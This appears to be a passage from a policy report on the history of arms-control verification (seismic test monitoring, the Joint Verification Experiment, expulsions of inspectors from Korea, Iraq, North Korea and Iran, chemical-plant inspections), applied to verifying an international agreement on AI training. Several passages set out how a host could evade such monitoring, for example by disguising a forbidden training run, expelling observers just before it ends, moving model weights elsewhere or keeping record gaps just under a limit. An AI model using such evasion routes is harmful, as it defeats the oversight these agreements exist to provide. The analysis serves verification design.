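Contact with Soviet scientists was much more limited. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on cultural and scientific exchanges in January 1958 and signed a memorandum on peaceful atomic energy in 1959. These arrangements let physicists visit each other's civilian institutes but not their weapons laboratories. In the same years, diplomats discussed a worldwide network of posts to detect nuclear tests, but the talks stalled partly over how many foreigners would work at each post.

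By the 1980s the main dispute was about the size of underground tests. A 1974 treaty limited each one to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved it, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were complying. The Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on the seismic waves from its tests.

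The accusation probably arose because American analysts misjudged how rock affects seismic waves. They had derived their formula mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries them better, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when an 80-kiloton test on an Alaskan island looked like 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula. In 1977 a government panel accepted that the estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested because it did not want to risk underestimating a test.

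On May 28, 1986, a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, who conceived the project, writes in the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988) that the Soviet Union had never before let in American scientists to verify arms control. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC put the first year's cost at $2.4 million and expected the instruments to detect explosions of a few tons.

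The Soviet stations stood 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site, which the Americans could not enter. But the Soviet side gave the Americans geological data and let them choose where to put the instruments, according to *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018). The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada locations only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred way of measuring tests. The seismologists declined, and had to choose the locations from documents.

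Moscow stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 but announced in early 1987 that it no longer felt bound by this moratorium. That February, Soviet officials told the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* quotes Jacob Scherr of the NRDC as saying that they had known from the start that they would have to shut down for a test. The Americans could therefore tell from the order that a test was coming, but they could not measure it with their instruments off.

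This added little as a warning, because the Soviet government had already said that it might resume testing, and seismometers around the world would detect a large explosion. Under a test ban, however, the same order would have been strong evidence of a breach, because everyone already knew what a shutdown meant. An agreement on AI could borrow the idea by listing the few reasons a host may send observers out of a building and how long each exclusion may last. Any other exclusion would then be easier to interpret.

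From 1988 the two sides moved the stations much farther from the test site. According to *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990), the expanding network that grew out of these stations would run during every Soviet test. The scientists had lost the advantage of being close, but they no longer had to switch the stations off during tests.

Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed seismologists who had taken part, most of whom said specialists already knew the main results. They think the project's real achievement was showing publicly that monitoring worked. It influenced some politicians. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, though negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

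### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure large Soviet nuclear tests at the test site. Its method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1987. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. Moscow preferred seismic measurements from a distance. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on one nuclear explosion in each country.

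The experiment required unusual access to both countries' test sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that 34 American technicians were preparing the test in Kazakhstan, and that six of the Soviet scientists in Nevada had already been there for three ordinary American tests. Soviet officials let American military transport planes cross Soviet territory and let the Americans bring their own drilling rig, according to the same newspaper's *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

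The Nevada explosion took place on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet one on September 14. Washington kept the official on-site results secret even though Moscow did not object to publication, as Cochran complained to the Senate. But The Washington Post obtained the CORRTEX readings for Nevada, and the Soviet news agency TASS published a seismic figure. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) and *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) give independent seismic estimates for the Soviet test.

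| Test | Method | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | CORRTEX cable beside the bomb | 155–163 |
| Nevada | Soviet seismic instruments far away | 140 |
| Kazakhstan | Seismic waves, Sykes and Ekstrom | 113 |
| Kazakhstan | Four seismic stations within 750 km, Priestley and colleagues | 118 |

The American method had thus indicated that an American test broke the 150-kiloton limit. TASS reported that the true yield was 140 kilotons, as planned. If so, the CORRTEX reading was 11% to 16% too high, well within the 30% error that the method's supporters claimed. The State Department declared that the test had complied. Both governments could treat the reading as an error because the test was a demonstration, but the same reading from a secretive rival's test could have started a crisis. The treaty's "whoops" clause, as negotiators called it, excused one or two slight and unintended breaches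 a year. A limit on AI training runs would probably need a similar clause, because companies cannot always predict exactly how much computing a project will need.

The seismic estimates were also imprecise. Sykes and Ekstrom's figure of 113 kilotons agreed closely with the on-site measurements, but its 95% range ran from about 70 to 183, so seismology alone could not have ruled out a breach by that one test.

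### How much an error matters

In the 1970s American officials considered seismic estimates accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials in the Reagan administration told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring above 600. A state planning to cheat could not count on low measurements throughout a series of tests.

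Combining several methods with independent errors gives a more accurate estimate. If each method is accurate to a factor of *K*, *n* of them together are accurate to a factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*. Three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, together give a factor of about 1.5. Some of the useful seismic waves are too weak to measure from far away, which was a good reason to put stations inside the Soviet Union. An observer could similarly combine estimates of a training run's size from electricity use, network traffic and job logs, as long as the host could not falsify them all together.

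The mistake about the rock, by contrast, affected every measurement equally, so averaging could not remove it. The best remedy was to record explosions of known size in Kazakhstan, which required Soviet cooperation. The Joint Verification Experiment's clearest contribution to verification was to provide one such explosion, and both governments also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests. Two AI powers could cheaply run a similar experiment by measuring an agreed training run together before either has accused the other of anything.

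Neither Cochran's account nor van der Vink and Paine's is neutral, since Cochran and Paine worked for the NRDC and wanted a complete test ban. They argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a ban, because the cable is useless against unannounced tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Defense Department, likewise wrote in 1988 that time spent on such techniques made it easier to resist demands for a full ban.

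The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, and it took effect that December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on October 24, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the treaty's long-negotiated rules.

### American scientists in Russia's closed cities

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the measurements mattered less than the chance to meet American weapons scientists. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that both sides trace their later cooperation to those meetings. Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992.

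By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and American officials feared that unpaid Russian scientists might sell their skills or plutonium. In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two weapons-design laboratories visited the American counterparts, Los Alamos and Livermore. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos and John Nuckolls of Livermore then travelled to Sarov and Snezhinsk, the closed cities where the Russian directors worked.

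The scientists began with physics experiments that interested both sides, such as using explosives to create very strong magnetic fields. From 1994 their largest task was securing plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet system had relied on guards, closed cities and the fear of punishment, and its inventory records were often poor. American and Russian teams installed fences, cameras, radiation detectors at exits and computerised record systems. The work spread to dozens of sites and cost the United States well over $1 billion. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* also lists symposia on keeping warheads safe and secure among the laboratories' joint activities.

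American teams could usually inspect the improvements that their government was paying for, but Russia kept them out of many of the most sensitive buildings. Russian staff did the work there and sent photographs or other evidence. Russian scientists visited the American laboratories under escort and had no comparable programme for checking American plutonium. The Americans' access therefore resembled an auditor's and depended on Russia's need for money. A leading AI state would have no such need, so a follower could not buy similar access.

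The laboratories did make some progress on verification. In August 2000 scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an instrument that measured a plutonium component in a sealed container. Coloured lights showed whether the component met agreed tests, while the underlying measurements stayed hidden. Harack and colleagues say this kind of check would remove the conflict between transparency and security. Developing the instrument took years of work by people who knew which information had to stay secret, and the two governments never included it in a treaty.

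As Russia grew richer, its government became less willing to accept American help and its security service restricted visits. The main agreement governing the work expired in June 2013, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower one. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the US Energy Department suspended much of the contact between laboratories. That December, Russian officials said they would end most of the joint security work at their sites. An observer could infer from the Americans' departure that relations were bad, but not that Russia was about to do something forbidden with its plutonium.

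### The Chinese exchanges and the Cox report

The Chinese exchanges were smaller. American weapons scientists had been visiting China since about 1980, and in the mid-1990s their laboratories started a formal programme with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The two sides discussed how to guard and count nuclear material, control exports and monitor a test ban. In July 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material.

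On May 25, 1999, a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged in a published report that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the most advanced, the W-88, and that Chinese scientists had used visits and exchanges to gather more.

A Chinese document that American intelligence obtained in 1995 contained accurate classified details of the W-88, which was good evidence that some secrets had leaked. In April 1999, intelligence analysts concluded that espionage had probably helped China's weapons programme, but they could not separate its effect from that of published work and China's own research. They also found that China had not yet deployed any new weapon as a result of the spying. Later that year, scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

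The best-known suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who wrote computer codes at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, and prosecutors charged him that December with 59 offences, mostly for copying secret files onto unprotected computers and tapes. They never charged him with spying. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secrets. The judge apologised to him for his treatment.

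Prosecutors proved more against Peter Lee, a physicist not related to him. In 1997 he admitted giving Chinese scientists classified information about laser experiments during a 1985 visit to Beijing. Both men were American citizens with security clearances, so stricter rules for foreign visitors would not have stopped either. Peter Lee's case shows that the host's own scientists can leak information when they travel abroad, even if no foreigner enters the laboratory.

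But the laboratories had been careless about visitors. Congressional auditors found in 1997 that two of the three main weapons laboratories ran background checks on only a small share of visitors from countries the government considered sensitive. After the Cox report, Congress restricted those visits until the laboratories improved their checks, and the Energy Department began giving lie-detector tests to some of its staff. China suspended the exchange. Cooperation on nuclear security resumed slowly in the following decade, and the two countries opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016.

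The scandal ended the exchange, although nobody had shown that its official meetings were a major source of the leaks. Resident observers in an AI company would face the same risk. If someone stole a model while Chinese inspectors were in the building, American politicians would probably demand that the inspectors leave before investigators had found the thief. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether the Americans were panicking or using the theft as an excuse to remove the inspectors.

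### Would the guests have noticed a breach?

An incident in 1997 tested whether friendships with Russian weapons scientists could help verify Russia's conduct. The year before, Russia had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. On August 16, instruments detected a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, where American intelligence had recently seen activity, and some US officials suspected a secret test. American scientists regularly visited Sarov and Snezhinsk, but they worked away from the test site and on other subjects. Seismologists resolved the question by showing that the tremor had come from beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site.

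Russian colleagues could have told their American friends that there had been no test, but a cheating government would have wanted them to say the same, so their word alone would have proved little. Personal ties are more useful once there is physical evidence to discuss, because scientists who respect each other can settle a technical argument without suspecting a trick. Shaner, in *The Joint Verification Experiments as a Global Non-Proliferation Exercise*, credits the 1988 tests with creating that respect.

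Even a guest who learns something alarming may be unable to tell anyone. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* reports that around March 1944 Groves remarked privately that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, which appalled many scientists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, later recalled hearing him say so. Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of that year, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. He had to agree not to discuss his reasons, and his colleagues believed he had gone home because of his family, so his departure did not alert the outside world. The inspectors at Votkinsk were better protected because they could telephone their embassy at any time.

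In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that the physicists in those countries were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. He could infer this because the same physicists had published freely a few years earlier. Leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so a rival would have trouble noticing if they stopped discussing another.

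## Four expulsions of inspectors and what they signalled

Flyorov's only evidence was missing articles. A government whose inspectors abroad have just lost access is in a similar position, because it knows the reports have stopped but not why. Arms inspectors have lost access in South Korea, Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Nuclear weapons followed in both Koreas, investigators found no stockpiles in Iraq, and the outcome in Iran is unknown.

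### South Korea, 1956 to 1958

The armistice of July 27, 1953 stopped the Korean War and limited the weapons on both sides. Paragraph 13(d) let each side replace worn-out weapons piece for piece with the same type, but not bring in better ones. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check this. The US-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission stationed inspection teams at five ports of entry on each side.

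The inspection teams saw very little in the North. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) reports that they had to announce checks two hours ahead and could not examine original documents. The trains they inspected always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation thought that effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites instead of five. Inspectors saw more in the South until April 1954, when the Command imposed similar restrictions there.

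American officials concluded that the inspections restricted only their own side. By May 1956 the Command had filed 1,969 reports on combat material, while the North had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The Americans also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying. Washington first tried to get the inspectors to leave voluntarily. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief*, a Swiss and Swedish withdrawal would have given the Command authority to remove the Poles and Czechoslovaks from their posts. Sweden was tired of a task it could not perform, but neither Sweden nor Switzerland wanted to leave on American terms.

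On May 31, 1956 the Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South and gave the teams at Inchon, Pusan and Kunsan ten days to leave. A letter on June 8 confirmed that the suspension would start the next day, which left the commission's secretariat four hours to act, Jonsson writes. By June 12 all the teams, from North and South, were in the demilitarised zone.

The Command said at the time that it would continue to observe paragraph 13(d). It told the United Nations that the suspension was a "remedial step" that would last only while the other side remained in default (*Editorial Note*, US State Department, Office of the Historian). On June 21, 1957, however, it declared that it no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d) (second *Editorial Note*, Office of the Historian). The announced programme of new weapons still did "not include at this time" the Honest John rocket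 or the 280-millimetre gun, both of which could fire nuclear warheads. Lemnitzer, the American commander, complained to Washington about this restriction (*Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United Nations Command*). Seven months later, the White House's *Introduction into Korea of Dual-Capable Weapons* (1958) reported that both weapons were due in Korea by the end of January. US forces confirmed their arrival on January 28.

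Lee (2009), in *US Deployment of Nuclear Weapons in 1950s South Korea*, argues that Washington removed the inspectors to prepare for deploying nuclear weapons there. American generals had discussed sending nuclear-capable weapons to Korea as early as January 1956, five months before the expulsion. The weapons could also save money, because Washington was giving South Korea about $800 million a year and wanted it to accept a smaller army.

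But in June 1956 the American government had not yet decided. President Eisenhower approved the plan only that December, and a few weeks earlier the State Department was still resisting it because bringing in the rocket and the gun "would generally be regarded as a violation of the Armistice Agreement" (Sebald, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*). So in June even an honest American official could not have reliably told an outsider whether the expulsion was the start of a nuclear deployment. Removing the inspectors made the later breach easier, whatever the motive.

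Few people saw the expulsion as a warning. *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a newspaper editorial from June 1956, argued that it "should cause little surprise" because inspection had been ineffective for years. North Korea protested but agreed to temporarily withdraw the teams on its side. When the Command renounced paragraph 13(d), the North's representative accused it of turning South Korea into a base for atomic warfare. He was soon proved right, but his government could do little about it. Lee describes how, in the 1960s, North Korea moved factories and defences underground and massed troops near the border. It also asked the Soviet Union and then China for help building a bomb, but both refused.

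This case is the closest to a leading AI state's position, because the stronger side removed the observers and the weaker side had no good way to punish it.

### Iraq, 1998 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to make sure it did. The inspectors destroyed a great deal, but according to the Arms Control Association, Iraq denied for four years that it had ever had a biological programme. By 1998 it had also failed to account for thousands of chemical warheads. The inspectors could not trace about 16,000 unfilled munitions, 550 filled with mustard gas, and some 4,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation.

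In December 1998, after a series of confrontations, the inspectors withdrew hours before the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq for not cooperating. Iraq did not expel them that month, but it kept most inspections from resuming until 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2004) notes that the gap left the state of Iraq's weapons programmes uncertain. Many governments and experts thought Iraq was hiding weapons, since it seemed to have no other reason to endure years of economic sanctions. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003.

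The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war (Kerr, in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). RFE/RL reported that he could not rule out hidden stocks but believed there were none. The pre-war assessments were more accurate about Iraq's intentions than about its weapons, since Saddam Hussein did hope to restart some programmes once sanctions ended.

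Saddam had several reasons to obstruct inspectors even if he had no weapons to hide. He wanted to preserve his scientists' expertise, protect his regime and avoid humiliation. Many Iraqis also believed that chemical weapons had saved their country in its war with Iran, so he may not have wanted to convince Iran that the weapons were gone.

Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons and could not prove it later. The missing munitions, the obstruction and the long absence of inspectors were less independent as signs of hidden weapons than they seemed, because much of this evidence came from the same secret destruction and the same suspicious government. An AI company that deleted a forbidden model without a witness would have a similar problem, and perhaps a worse one, because a copy of the model weights is much easier to hide than 4,000 tons of chemicals.

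### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored the site with metal seals and 15 cameras. Inspectors worked there in pairs, typically for two weeks at a time, and could make surprise visits within an hour. They could confirm that the frozen plants were idle, but could not tell what North Korea was doing elsewhere. In October 2002 the US government announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, the other main route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted this. The fuel deliveries stopped the next month.

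According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022*, North Korea then told the IAEA on December 12 that it was restarting its reactor, and asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras. Between December 22 and 24 it cut the seals itself and disabled the surveillance equipment. It ordered the inspectors out on December 27, and they left on December 31 with the broken seals and the camera tapes.

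Other governments therefore learned little from the expulsion that North Korea had not announced nearly three weeks earlier. In January North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. According to Kerr's *North Korea Chronology*, by the end of April it had told American diplomats that it had nuclear weapons and had finished extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. US intelligence already believed that North Korea had one or two weapons made from older plutonium.

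The expulsion gave other governments a clear warning, but they did not use it to stop the programme. The IAEA's board condemned North Korea on January 6, 2003 and referred it to the UN Security Council on February 12. On April 9 the council declined to condemn it because China and Russia were opposed (Lederer, 2003, *Security Council refuses to condemn North Korea*). North Korea tested a nuclear device on October 9, 2006, more than 45 months after the inspectors left. Everyone could detect the explosion, and the council, which had not agreed to act on the expulsion, imposed sanctions five days later.

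The inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement. North Korea barred them from Yongbyon on October 9, 2008 and let them back in four days later, an IAEA chronology shows. On April 14, 2009, North Korea ended all cooperation and said it would restart every facility. The inspectors removed their seals the next day and left on April 16, the IAEA (2009) reported. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test in May, and the Security Council tightened sanctions on June 12.

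The delay was much shorter in 2009 because North Korea already had a bomb. It did not need to expel the inspectors to carry out the test, so the expulsion and the test were probably two results of the same political decision. The exclusion in 2008 had no lasting effect. North Korea shut out inspectors three times in less than seven years, with different consequences each time.

### How much an expulsion reveals

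Suppose other governments think there is a 5% chance that a host is planning a breakout, a rapid move to gain a decisive capability that it had agreed not to seek. If a host planning a breakout expels its observers 80% of the time, and an innocent host expels them 5% of the time, then an expulsion should raise those governments' estimate from 5% to about 46%.

Among 10,000 such hosts, 500 would be planning a breakout, and 400 of those would expel their observers. Of the 9,500 innocent hosts, 475 would do the same. An expulsion would therefore raise the estimated chance that a host is planning a breakout from 5% to about 46% (400 of 875). If innocent hosts expelled observers 20% of the time instead of 5%, there would be 1,900 false alarms, and the chance after an expulsion would be only 17%.

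| How often innocent hosts expel observers | Chance of breakout after an expulsion | Chance of breakout if observers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 7% | 2.6% |

Whether 46% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that ignoring a real breakout would do three times as much harm as punishing an innocent host. Acting is then worthwhile if the chance of a breakout is above 25%. A government should therefore act at 46% and wait at 17%, although the two estimates differ only in how often innocent hosts are assumed to expel inspectors.

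Innocent hosts may expel inspectors for many reasons. They may fear an attack, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, or want a bargaining chip. They may suspect the observers of spying, or resent rules that seem to bind only one side, as the Americans did in Korea. An agreement can reduce these false alarms by giving hosts a milder option. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the host could have one misbehaving inspector removed without closing the post.

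The assumed 80% expulsion rate among cheating hosts may be much too high for AI, because a host that can do the forbidden work at another site has little reason to expel its observers. If only 20% of cheating hosts expelled them, the chance of breakout after an expulsion would again be only 17%, even with few false alarms. The observers' continued presence would also provide little reassurance, lowering the chance of a breakout only from 5% to 4.2%.

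History cannot establish the true rates, because four countries are too few and people remember expulsions that led to a bomb or a war better than those that ended after four days. The calculation also assumes that a host either has a plan or does not, but the American government in 1956 was still arguing about its plan.

### Iran's loss of access by small steps

Iran restricted IAEA inspectors gradually. The 2015 nuclear deal had given the agency unusually wide access, but the United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal. It removed surveillance cameras in June 2022, and in September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Throughout these years, inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but they lost track of how many centrifuges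 (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran was making.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The next month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Some inspections of undamaged sites later resumed, but a second war began on February 28, 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warned in Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) that by mid-September the inspectors had had almost no access for six months.

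Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under continuous aggression, according to its state broadcaster (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). Grossi argues that an interim deal between Washington and Tehran requires access for inspectors, but Iran says the key sites will stay closed until there is a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

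The stalemate continued into late November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the agency had lost track of this stock for a year and a half.

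Iran has an obvious innocent reason to keep inspectors out, because their findings could help its enemies choose targets. Suppose a country in its position would shut inspectors out 60% of the time if it were innocent and 80% of the time if it were building a bomb. If outsiders already put the chance of a bomb project at 30%, an exclusion would raise their estimate only to about 36%. These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for Iran, but they show that an exclusion can change outsiders' beliefs very little, even when outsiders have good reason to be worried.

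The years before the 2025 war show why a gradual loss of access is hard to answer. Each step was too small to justify a crisis, let alone an attack, and once other governments had tolerated it, they judged the next step against the lower level of access. Suppose that each step is 1.5 times as likely if the host is planning a breakout as if it is not, and that the steps are independent. Seven steps would raise the chance of a breakout from 5% to 47%, about as much as the sudden expulsion in the earlier example. But no single step would raise it by more than ten percentage points, so a government that responds only to a large, sudden change would not respond to any of them.

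The steps may not be independent, however. If all seven came from a single quarrel about sanctions, they should count as little more than one step, and the chance might be only about 7%. Two careful analysts could therefore reach estimates of 7% and 47% from the same record, and a government that would rather not act could choose the lower one.

Lost records are also hard to replace. If inspectors returned to Iran, they would have to work out where the uranium had been since June 2025. In an AI laboratory, a gap in the compute records could hide a completed training run.

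Two AI powers could deal with this by agreeing in advance how much total lost access would count as an expulsion. They might allow gaps in up to 1% of the records each quarter, or about 22 hours. If the largest permitted training run took a site 30 days, the gaps could hide only about 3% of another run that size. Hosts would probably learn to stay just below the limit, but the other side would at least have decided beforehand how much it was willing to miss.

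### The time left to respond

An expulsion is useful as a warning only if other states can respond before the host gains the capability.

| Inspectors lose access | What followed | Delay | Response by other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, June 1956 | US nuclear weapons arrived, January 1958 | About 19 months | Protests |
| Iraq, December 1998 | Investigators found no stockpiles | None found | Bombing at once, invasion in 2003 |
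| North Korea, December 2002 | First nuclear test, October 2006 | 45 months | Condemnation and talks, then sanctions after the test |
| North Korea, April 2009 | Second nuclear test, May 2009 | Less than 7 weeks | Stronger sanctions after the test |
| Iran, July 2025 | Still unknown | 17 months so far | Demands for access, and a second war |

The most forceful response was against Iraq, which had no stockpiles. The 1998 bombing came within hours because the United States and Britain had their forces ready and had already decided what non-cooperation meant. With North Korea, governments took longer to decide and did much less, although they had better evidence. A state can prepare to respond to an expulsion almost immediately, but then has little time to find out whether the host is innocent.

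International institutions would probably be too slow for AI. After the inspectors left North Korea in 2002, the IAEA's board took six days to condemn the expulsion and 43 days to refer it to the Security Council. The council declined to condemn North Korea on the 99th day. The referral alone would have used up most of the seven weeks allowed in the earlier worked example. If a leading laboratory were improving its models at twice its rival's pace, its lead would grow by about 99 days in that time.

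The gap between expulsion and capability could be much shorter than seven weeks. If a host expelled observers before starting a large training run, other states might have several months. But a host could disguise the run as permitted work and expel the observers a few days before it finished. It could also break the agreement by using a powerful model it already had for AI research, in which case it would have the capability before the observers left.

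After the inspectors left in 2002, North Korea still had to load fuel and run the reactor. This work was visible, and US officials confirmed the restart within two months. An AI data centre could switch to forbidden work with little visible change. Developers might also spread the work across many sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to do this for a large training run with little loss of efficiency.

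Other states could gain some time to investigate if their first responses are reversible, such as stopping chip exports. They could also make expulsions easier to interpret with a rule requiring a host that removed its observers to shut down the site, which other states could check from outside by monitoring its electricity use and heat. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar rule that requires an operator to switch off chips if inspectors cannot confirm what the chips are doing.

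Suppose innocent hosts expel observers 20% of the time, so that an expulsion alone means a 17% chance of a breakout. Suppose also that 90% of innocent hosts then obey the shutdown rule, but only 10% of hosts planning a breakout do. The chance of a breakout would then be 65% if the site kept running and about 2% if it shut down. The rule would also discourage hosts from expelling observers over a minor quarrel, because a shutdown is expensive.

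The real difference would probably be smaller. An innocent company with millions of customers might refuse to turn off its computers, and a dishonest one could copy its model to another site before shutting down the declared one.

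## Foreign inspectors in chemical plants, Chinese audit firms and ZTE

The inspectors who lost access in Korea, Iraq and Iran were checking governments and armies, but a frontier AI laboratory usually belongs to a private company, which has legal rights and trade secrets to protect from competitors. Foreign inspectors have visited private chemical plants for more than 25 years under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Americans have also inspected Chinese accounting firms whose clients sold shares in New York, and the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE, which depended on American parts.

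### What chemical companies declare

The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous and commercially useful they are. A fourth category covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but have equipment that could. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects sites in all four categories.

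| Class of plant | Example of what it makes | Minimum notice | Time limit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with almost no other use | Sarin, for research on protection | 24 hours | None | 11 |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, for plastics | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
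| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

The notice periods and time limits come from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a government guide for companies. The inspection numbers come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in March that travel costs and security problems might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

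The system starts with annual declarations, in which a Schedule 2 site reports how much of each chemical it made, used, bought and sold, in which building and for what purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the threshold for declaration at 1 kilogram a year for the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals and 1 tonne for the least dangerous, and the threshold for inspection at ten times those amounts. Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures on. The British office deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The office reports on the past year within 90 days of its end, and on plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the next year starts.

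The OPCW then chooses which sites to visit. For Schedule 2 sites, it considers the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. It must also keep the exact date of these inspections unpredictable. After the first visit, the OPCW and the host government normally have 90 days to conclude a facility agreement, which sets how often inspectors will come and what procedures they will follow.

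Inspectors rarely visit most plants. They visit British Schedule 2 sites every three or four years. In the fourth class, Britain declared about 69 sites a year between 2023 and 2025 and received 13 inspections in total, an average of one per site about every 16 years.

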